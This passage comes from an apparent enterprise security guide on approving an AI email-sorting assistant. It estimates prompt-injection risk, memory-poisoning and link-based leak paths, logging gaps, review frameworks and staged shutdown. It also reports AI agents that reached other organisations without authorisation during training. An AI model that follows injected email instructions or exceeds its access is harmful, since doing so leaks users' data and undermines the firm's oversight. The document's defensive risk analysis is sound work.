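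These four designs have the same access scope, so an access review would give them identical entries, even though the highest expected exposure is 225 times the lowest. The last design reduces the chance of at least one compromise in a year to about 26%.

The 45 days is an average because an attacker could plant a memory at any point between two reviews. It holds only if the reviewer recognises every planted memory. If each review caught only half of them, the average would rise to 135 days and the exposure to 202.5 user-days. The alert row likewise holds only if the alert catches every compromise. If it missed one in five and those lasted 45 days, the average would be 10.6 days and the exposure 15.9 user-days, mostly from the missed compromises.

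User-days measure exposure but not the size of the loss. A single day is enough for the false payment, and one day of exposure for the finance director's mailbox can cause a greater loss than a month for a trainee's. The measure is most useful for the second attack path, where the attacker gains something every morning.

### The two least certain inputs

The firm can count its emails, but it can't calculate what share contain injections because it may not detect them all. The closest public measurement covers web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases, then checked the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

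That is close to the assumed rate for email, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The search covered explicit text, so it would have missed instructions that were disguised or in images, and the researchers call their count a lower bound. But site operators had placed about 80% of the injections it found. Many of these were meant to spoil automated copying of a site, for example by telling the model to return random numbers. Such instructions would do little harm in an inbox, and nobody knows whether they are as common there.

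Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. Small open models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Benchmarks that use stronger attacks give a similar range, from 0.2% for one attempt on Opus 5 to the 3.77% average that TechRepublic reports for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the firm's true rate were 0.2%, it could let the assistant sort all its mail and expect 0.3 compromises a year, as few as if it limited the assistant to the messages users ask about.

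The firm may want to use a cheaper model for such repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's larger models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating graphical interfaces, which the sorting assistant doesn't do. The cheaper model may therefore be adequate here, but the firm should test it on mail.

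The way the controller prepares each email also affects the success rate. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed 3.9% of injections when they received a page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its HTML. Plain text keeps the hidden words but removes the signs that they were hidden. Some of the difference is misleading, because about a fifth of the HTML trials ended in errors, mostly when the page was too long for the model. The finding still supports removing invisible text from each email before converting it to plain text for the sorting assistant.

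Changing both uncertain inputs tenfold in each direction gives these expected compromises per year:

| Emails carrying an injection | 0.1% succeed | 1% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 15 | 150 |

The estimates range from one compromise in about 67 years to nearly three a week, so the firm can't conclude that it should expect a compromise this year. The 78% has no value as a forecast.

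Comparisons between designs are much more reliable, because both uncertain inputs multiply every row of the exposure table equally and cancel when the team compares one row with another. In every cell above, memory with 90-day reviews produces 45 times the exposure of a design in which nothing persists, and reading only the messages users ask about cuts the number of compromises to a fifth.

The team should also vary the inputs that don't cancel. Turning memory off reduces exposure more than restricting what the assistant reads does (45-fold versus fivefold). That order would reverse if planted memories lasted less than five days on average, or if users asked about fewer than one message in 45. A tenfold drop in either input would be enough. If an alert took 20 days instead of two, the exposure would be 30 user-days, still less than half the figure without an alert but 20 times the figure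 without memory.

The 78% also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their collection. Suppose the firm's 150 emails came in ten batches of 15 copies, and each batch had a 1% chance of working on everyone who received it and otherwise worked on no one. The expected number of compromises would still be 1.5, but the chance of having any would fall to about 10%. Because a successful batch would compromise 15 people at once, the response plan would need a way to clear many accounts together.

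### Narrowing the estimate and avoiding false precision

Mail filters can give the firm a partial count of injections. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a feature that checks incoming mail for injections, classifies any it detects as high-confidence phishing, and quarantines them before an assistant can read them. According to a copy of Microsoft's notice, the feature requires Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5.

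At the assumed rate, about 38 injected emails would arrive each quarter. If the filter quarantined 375, and a sample showed that most were real injections, the assumed rate would be about ten times too low. A count of only four would be harder to interpret, because the filter might be missing most of the injected emails.

The team shouldn't simply reduce the expected number of compromises by the filter's catch rate. The emails that get past a filter, as EchoLeak's did, may be better written than those it catches, and so more likely to work on the model.

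False precision does the most harm when people see a number without the worksheet behind it. "67.5 exposed user-days" looks like a measurement, but the injection rate used to calculate it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A manager who sees only that figure may reject a design at 67.5 and accept one at 60, though the difference is meaningless. The firm should report the central estimate with its range and name the input that adds the most uncertainty. It can state the ratios between designs with more confidence.

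A rough comparison with public evidence can also help test the assumed rates. At those rates, 1,000 similar firms would suffer 1,500 compromises a year in total, but most of the attacks that Brodt and colleagues reviewed were researchers' demonstrations. Either the assumed rates are too high or many compromises go unnoticed, and a firm with weak audit coverage couldn't tell which.

### Ranking by impact

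Security teams have traditionally ranked risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for AI systems at massive scale, where behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It says that multiplying a severe harm by a small probability "often creates false comfort". It recommends prioritising risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Teams may rely on human review and escalation for a rare but severe failure, but they need automated controls for a frequent one.

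The scale argument is weaker for a single firm. The sorting assistant runs 500,000 times a year, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once every two years. Multiplication can also account for scale if the team uses expected events per year instead of probability per interaction. The better reason to follow Microsoft's advice here is that the firm knows more about its possible losses than about strangers' intentions.

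Suppose that, before any new controls, one compromise in ten leads to a serious leak and one in 50 leads to a false payment. Suppose also that the assistant misfiles one important message in every 10,000 external emails, or 1,500 a year, and that one in 100 of those errors leads to a missed deadline.

| Scenario (all figures assumed) | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss | If injections are 10 times rarer | If 10 times more common |
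|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through a stored preference | 0.15 | £500,000 | £75,000 | £7,500 | £750,000 |
| False payment | 0.03 | £200,000 | £6,000 | £600 | £60,000 |
| Missed notice | 15 | £2,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

Ranking the threats by impact puts the leak first, the false payment second and the missed notice third, whatever the injection rate. If they are ranked by expected loss, the missed notice could come first, second or third, depending on an injection rate that nobody has measured in email. Likelihood then determines the response to each threat. Missed notices happen more than once a month, so code has to protect important messages automatically. False payments are rare enough that a person can phone the supplier about each change of bank details.

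Impact-first ranking has weaknesses. The loss figures are also estimates, and if a leak cost only £100,000, the payment would rank first. Almost any assistant with mailbox access could leak the whole mailbox, so a large company may end up with dozens of threats tied at the top. Impact also doesn't determine how much to spend. A control that costs £20,000 a year and prevents every leak pays for itself at the central estimate, but not if injections are ten times rarer. The firm has to consider likelihood when deciding what to spend, even if its estimate is poor.

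A workable method combines the two:

1. The team lists all the scenarios before ranking any. The Shostack + Friends Blog warns that teams in a hurry prioritise the threats that come to mind first, or stop searching when the budget for fixes seems full. A team that thought only of attackers would have left out the missed notice.
2. It writes down what the assistant must never do, whatever the benefit. Microsoft recommends setting such boundaries early. At this firm, the assistant must never change payment details or send mail.
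3. It groups the remaining scenarios by impact. Clinton offers a quick scale of scope times severity, which considers how much the failure could reach and whether the result would be an anomaly, an annoyance, a data exposure or a true incident.
4. Every scenario in the top group gets a response plan, even if it seems unlikely.
5. Expected frequency decides whether that response relies on code or on people.
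6. The team uses products such as exposed user-days only to compare designs against the same threat, where the uncertain inputs largely cancel, or to judge the price of a control across the full range of estimates.

### The decision record

The firm can approve the assistant, approve it with named conditions, or refuse it. Clinton advises reviewers to look for the conditions under which they would approve a use, and most of those conditions here come from the attack paths.

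| Condition before launch | What it prevents | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is off, and employees type their sorting preferences on a settings page that the assistant can't edit. Each preference expires after 90 days. | A compromise that lasts beyond one run | A removal test with no surviving markers |
| The controller removes invisible text before the model reads an email. | Hidden instructions, but not visible ones | Test emails using several ways of hiding text |
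| Summaries contain no images, and links lead only to messages in the employee's own mailbox. | The leak through an outside link | Code review and a test summary |
| Accounts staff confirm changed bank details by phone, using a number already on file. | The false payment | A sample of recent changes |
| Code keeps messages from listed senders, or with listed phrases, in the inbox. | Many missed notices | 50 test notices, all still in the inbox |
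| An alert detects unusual filing, and the night analyst can stop the assistant. | The same fault continuing for days | A timed drill at night |

Approving the assistant without conditions would leave both attack paths open. Refusing it would be reasonable if the vendor couldn't turn memory off or restrict links, because preventing a leak would then depend mainly on the model's resistance. The firm could also limit the assistant to messages that users ask about. With memory off, this limit would reduce expected exposure from 1.5 to 0.3 user-days, but the assistant could no longer sort the inbox before people arrive.

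A pilot gives useful evidence about only some of these risks. If 100 people use the assistant for 60 working days, it will read 180,000 external emails. At the assumed rates, it will misfile about 18 important messages, which is enough to improve the list of protected senders. It will also read about two injections and has roughly a 2% chance of following at least one. A pilot without a compromise is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant resists attack, and the approval shouldn't cite it as such.

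The completed record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve with the six conditions above |
| Scope | Morning sorting for 2,000 employees, with the access listed in the review |
| Owner | Head of workplace systems, who keeps the evidence for each condition |
| Risk accepted by | Chief operating officer |
| Residual risk | A misleading summary or misfiled message lasting up to one day. Central estimate 1.5 compromises a year, range 0.015 to 150. Some missed notices will continue. |
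| Most uncertain input | Share of external emails carrying an injection |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Earlier expiry | Any change of model, connector, permitted action or memory setting |
| On expiry | Connectors switch off until someone renews the approval |

The owner and the person who accepts the risk have different jobs. The owner can show that the conditions hold, but may lack the authority to accept a £500,000 loss on the firm's behalf. Clinton stresses that accepting risk is a deliberate act by people with the authority to do it.

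The early-expiry entry exists because a date alone is too slow. Clinton warns that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't govern systems that change faster than the process can document them. A new model can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it describes. But in the company's tests of coding and computer use, run without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A firm that upgraded could lower its estimate of the risk from hostile email and still need to reassess what a dishonest employee could do with the assistant.

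## Making the questions part of the security programme

The sorting assistant's approval ends early if its model, connectors, permitted actions or memory setting changes, but this only works if somebody notices the change and repeats the tests. The simplest way to arrange that is to add the four questions to work the company already does. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises organisations to manage AI risk within their established security frameworks.

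### Six existing processes

The questions start at procurement, while the company can still walk away. The team asks the vendor for a trial tenant (the company's own separate area of the service), a list of logged events, and instructions for removing stored memory. Clinton lists seven requirements for any agent environment: identity from the company's own directory, connector allowlists, control over individual actions, sandboxing, egress limits, telemetry and an off switch. He suggests asking vendors which of these they can show working in the customer's systems today.

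Access recertification provides a regular deadline. The reviewer can enter the reference number of the assistant's decision record in the justification field of Microsoft's review report, and deny access if the record has expired.

Change management handles the events that reopen a review early. Security operations takes over the alerts and the hourly test event. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends building the baseline for a vendor-hosted agent from the logs of the systems it acts on. The company using the agent holds those logs, and the agent doesn't write them.

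*Incident response preparation AI systems* (Saul, 2026) lists four things to prepare for each system: a catalogue of its non-human identities, a map of its data flows, a description of how it fails, and a decision tree for containing it. The access review already supplies the first two. Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wants the description of failures to include places where a compromise could look like normal behaviour.

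A leaver's checklist usually ends with disabling the account. For assistants, it also needs to list the person's scheduled tasks, access tokens, shared instructions and any agents they created, each with a new owner or a deletion date. Internal transfers need the same check. An employee who moves from purchasing to sales loses access to the contract folder, but the assistant may still have a supplier's prices in its memory.

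Each question needs an owner who can fix what the tests find. The frequencies below are starting points.

| Question | Evidence required | Owner | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it reach and do? | Connector record, and test searches from ordinary accounts | Owner of the connected system | At each access review |
| What can make it act? | Trigger register, with injection test results by model version | The assistant's business owner | Quarterly |
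| Who can see what it does? | Measured times to notice and to stop, by day and by night | Head of security operations | Every six months |
| What will the logs prove? | Coverage test, naming any essential event that is missing | Incident response lead | Monthly, automated |
| What remains afterwards? | Removal test, and a list of live tokens, tasks and created agents | Identity team | Every six months, with a check at each departure |

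The incident response lead owns the coverage test because that team suffers most when a record is missing. The logging system's administrator has less reason to look for gaps.

### Events that reopen a review early

| Event | Questions to ask again | First test to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All four | Injection tests, then the essential log events |
| New connector, or a new action in an old one | Access, triggers and audit coverage | The nonsense-word test through the new connector |
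| New unattended trigger | Triggers and visibility | The stopping drill, at night |
| New memory feature | Persistence and audit coverage | Save a marker, look for its event, then remove it |
| Change to logging or retention | Audit coverage and visibility | Five repeats of each essential event |

The vendor makes many of these changes without asking the customer. To find them, the team can export the assistant's settings every night and compare the export with the decision record. Any difference in the model, connectors, actions, schedules, memory or logging opens a ticket. The comparison will miss changes to settings the vendor doesn't expose and to models whose version name stays the same, so the regular tests are still necessary.

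If the product lets customers stay on a fixed model version, the team can test the new one before switching. Otherwise employees get the new model before the team has tested it, and limits enforced in code have to contain any new behaviour during the tests. Clinton advises companies to design for the models they expect in six months. He warns against relying on elaborate prompts as controls, because later models make them obsolete and teams remove them. Any row in the trigger register that depends on prompt wording should therefore be among the first to get a new test.

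### What published frameworks ask

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is strongest on visibility and logs. Its "Monitoring and auditing" section calls for records of tool calls, memory interactions and privilege changes, and for independent monitoring that checks an agent's reports against system logs. The "Isolation" section recommends denying agents write access to logs, and "Human in the loop" recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The guidance defines triggers only as the conditions on which an agent acts, and covers hostile content separately. For persistence, it mainly recommends credentials that expire when a job ends.

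OWASP, a community project on software security, has two relevant lists. OWASP (2025) announced one of them, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025, with categories numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI01 as attackers altering an agent's goals through its natural-language input, and ASI06 as poisoned memory or context that affects later sessions. ASI07 covers forged messages between agents. ASI09 covers people trusting an agent too much, including operators who approve a harmful action because the agent's explanation is polished.

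OWASP (2026) published the newer list, which covers language-model applications in general, on 3 August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Data and model poisoning is fifth, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many search indexes store text) are ninth.

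Neither list has a category for missing logs, probably because both rank ways an application can cause harm. A missing log does no harm by itself, but it can hide harm from another cause.

Anthropic's question about untrusted content omits schedules and system errors. Its observability question establishes whether events reach the SIEM, but not whether any are missing. None of its four questions covers persistence.

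Much of NIST's material on agents is unfinished. Under an executive order of September 2026, the agency now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes planned sets of controls for assistants, single agents and groups of agents, but so far outlines only the set for predictive AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft with a broader scope. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guide and examine whether its log-management guide needs changes.

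Two documents from October 2026 are more immediately useful. The first is NIST's ten design principles for agent identity, which grew out of a February concept paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own traceable identity, temporary and revocable access, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

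The second, from NIST and two other US agencies, covers incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it tells organisations to map and restrict persistence mechanisms, such as code planted to reopen access later. It also defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent. Because it treats anything caused by prompt injection as instructed, the definition excludes such actions. A company that copied it into its response plan would need another category for agent actions caused by a hostile email.

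ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. Its Annex A includes controls on operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) and event logs (A.6.2.8). Clinton values the standard because an up-to-date risk register and an executive risk council bring new findings to people who can accept the risk. He says a company certified to ISO 27001, the related standard for information security, can often use the same auditor for ISO/IEC 42001.

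*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) comes closest to covering all four questions. This independent, single-author report scores agents on 12 dimensions, including memory integrity, human oversight, and audit and replayability. None covers triggers as a whole, although the report's test scenarios include hostile inputs.

In the table, "well" means the framework addresses the question directly, and "thinly" means it covers only part of the question. The OWASP ratings apply to the ten categories in each list, not to the detailed advice under them.

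| Framework | Triggers | Visibility | Audit coverage | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Thinly: "What is agentic AI?", "Input management" | Well: "Visibility", "Monitoring and auditing" | Well: "Accountability", "Isolation" | Thinly: Appendix A |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Well: ASI01, ASI07 | Thinly: ASI09 | Not at all | Well: ASI06 |
| OWASP, language-model applications | Well: first category | Not at all | Not at all | Thinly: fifth and ninth |
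| Anthropic's four questions | Well for content: question 1 | Well: question 4 | Thinly: question 4 | Not at all |
| NIST's identity principles | Thinly: injection as a threat | Thinly: human involvement when stakes rise | Well: tamper-evident record | Thinly: revocable access |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not at all | Thinly: A.6.2.6 | Thinly: A.6.2.8 | Not at all |
| Sure | Thinly: "Retrieval Trust" | Thinly: "Human Oversight" | Well: "Audit and Replayability" | Well: "Memory Integrity" |

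None of these frameworks sets out all four questions together. The questions are a way to organise the work and aren't a standard, so a decision record shouldn't claim compliance with them. If an auditor wants a recognised reference, the team can add the OWASP category to each row of its registers. For example, it would label a planted memory ASI06.

### Vendor attestations and the company's own tests

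An attestation is an outside auditor's statement about a vendor's controls. A SOC 2 report, for instance, gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether those controls operated effectively over a stated period. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found the vendor's management system in line with the standard. Both are good evidence that the vendor is organised and that somebody independent has checked. The team should confirm that the scope of each document includes the product it is buying, since a certificate for a vendor's chat service may not cover its new agent.

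An attestation can't cover the customer's own settings, licences, file permissions and connectors, or guarantee that a particular event will be logged in future. Outside researchers found the gaps in Copilot's and Copilot Studio's logs by generating events and looking for the records. The company has to use its own tenant to test effective access, the essential log events, the removal of stored memory, and the off switch.

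A contract can supply information that tests won't. The company could ask for these terms, with periods adjusted to its own risks:

- The vendor reports any confirmed logging fault within five working days, with the event types and dates affected, even if customers don't have to do anything, as with the fault Korman found.
- The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model version and lets the customer test it first. Urgent safety fixes can arrive sooner, with notice on the same day.
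- New memory features, connector actions and unattended triggers stay off until the customer's administrator enables them.
- The vendor reports unauthorised access by any of its agents to the customer's systems, and preserves the related records.
- The customer can export its activity records throughout the contract and for 90 days after it ends.
- The customer may run injection and removal tests in its own tenant, including a final removal test before the tenant closes.

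A small customer may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. It can still follow the vendor's public notices and test more often. It should list any terms the vendor refused under residual risk in the decision record. Even a generous notice clause covers only faults the vendor knows about.

Notice of a breach can also arrive late. The TechRadar article describes incidents in which AI developers' agents reached other organisations during training or evaluation. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. An organisation that kept its logs for 90 days would have had six days to save them in the first case and would have lost the earliest ones in the second. Longer retention would have helped these organisations, whereas a contract might not have, because they were not necessarily customers of the developers.

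### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places logging duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, only for systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires these deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, can change that period.

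These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

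Article 111(2) of the Act also gives some existing systems a grace period, so a company with an older system should take legal advice on its exact compliance date.

The purchasing and sorting assistants probably fall outside both groups, but a new use could change their classification. If personnel staff began using the sorting assistant to rank job applicants, the company might become the deployer of a high-risk system without changing any permissions. A new use of this kind should therefore also reopen the review.

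Log retention settings should be checked before the duties begin, because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days and a 180-day default would fall just short. Paragraphs 2 and 5 of the same article require human oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what prompts intervention, the escalation route, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A completed stopping drill provides most of this evidence.

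DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* says that since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label deepfakes and certain AI-generated publications on matters of public interest. This transparency duty requires no logs.

### Tiered review

Four extra questions take time, and delay creates a security risk. Clinton writes that most unapproved adoption starts because the approved path is slow, and that unapproved tools have no telemetry and generally no off switch. The full set of tests is slow even when nothing fails, because the removal test alone includes a 48-hour wait. If every request had to go through the full set, some employees would connect an assistant without approval, and the company would know less than it does now.

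Only assistants that need the full review should go through it. Sure also accepts lighter evidence for agents whose actions have minor consequences. The three properties in Meta's Rule of Two give a quick way to sort requests.

| Tier | Which assistants | Evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A person starts each run. It can't change or send anything, has no memory, and handles untrusted input or private data but not both. | Five items, listed below | One working day |
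| Standard | Everything between the other two | Both registers, essential log events, one stopping drill | One week |
| Full | It has all three of Meta's properties, reads outside text unattended, or shares memory between users. | All the tests, a threat model and a decision record | Three weeks |

An assistant that answers questions about the staff handbook would get a light review. The daytime purchasing assistant would get a standard one. The overnight copy and the sorting assistant would need the full review.

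A light review keeps five things:

1. a named owner and an entry in the inventory;
2. a one-sentence answer to each of the four questions;
3. a test event that somebody has found in the SIEM;
4. an off switch that somebody has used successfully;
5. an expiry date, with the same early-review events as any other assistant.

Clinton says reviewers should move quickly if an agent reads no untrusted content, because the agent-specific risk is then near zero. Even a quick review should keep the third and fourth items, because his own incident-response agent read no untrusted content and still behaved in a new way after a model upgrade.

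Sorting requests into full, standard and light reviews can save a lot of staff time. Suppose a company receives 40 requests a quarter, and a full review takes five staff-days, a standard one two days and a light one two hours. Giving every request a full review would take 200 staff-days. If four requests need a full review, eight a standard one and 28 a light one, the total falls to 43 staff-days.

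Some requesters will understate what their assistant does to reach the light tier. The nightly comparison of settings catches many of these cases. For example, a mail connector on a supposedly internal assistant would open a ticket. A shared platform also helps. At Anthropic, compliance staff who weren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see them. If a company builds logging and egress limits into such a platform, reviewers can reuse the evidence for those controls with each new assistant.

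Clinton argues from experience and does not measure how much unapproved use falls when reviews are faster. A company can collect its own figures by tracking the median time from request to decision and the number of unapproved assistants it finds each quarter. If both rise, the review is probably too slow.

### A staged off switch

An analyst who can only stop an assistant by stopping it for everyone may hesitate to act on a single odd alert at 3 a.m. Clinton advises mapping Cowork's three levels of control before an incident. These correspond to stages 1, 3 and 4 in the table. Stages 2 and 5 are needed for unattended runs and stolen credentials.

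| Stage | Action | When to use it | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove one write action from one connector | The assistant misfiles or alters records | Reading and answering |
| 2 | Pause scheduled runs | The fault occurs while nobody is watching | Use by people at their desks |
| 3 | Withdraw access from one group | A hostile email reached one department | Everyone else's assistant |
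| 4 | Disable all connectors, including in active sessions | Data may be leaking, or the cause is unknown | Chat without company data |
| 5 | Revoke tokens and service identities in the connected systems | The vendor's console fails, or someone may have copied a token | Nothing that needs a connector |

The analyst should start with the smallest stage that breaks the attack path, which is often not stage 1. If the sorting assistant misfiles a notice, removing its permission to move messages is enough. That would not stop a leak through a link in the morning summary, because the leak needs only permission to read mail and write the summary. If the analyst suspects a leak, they should therefore start at stage 4.

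Saul suggests two questions for the decision tree: what the company can isolate without breaking production, and what harm doing nothing would cause. Stopping the sorting assistant by mistake means 2,000 people sort their own mail for a morning. A night analyst should be able to use the first four stages without asking anyone, since an administrator can reverse each in minutes. Someone more senior should decide on stage 5, because every affected employee may have to authorise the connectors again. When the assistant uses delegated identities, the team should revoke its authorisations and leave the employees' own accounts working.

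Some stops can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An attacker could send emails written to trigger such a rule, so an automatic stop should affect only the session or user involved.

Restarting needs a procedure too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the US agencies' practices for training and evaluation include confirming containment before agents resume work. For the sorting assistant, this would mean a clean removal test and new tokens. The team would then restore read access for a small group with people present, then the permission to move messages, and finally the 6 a.m. run.
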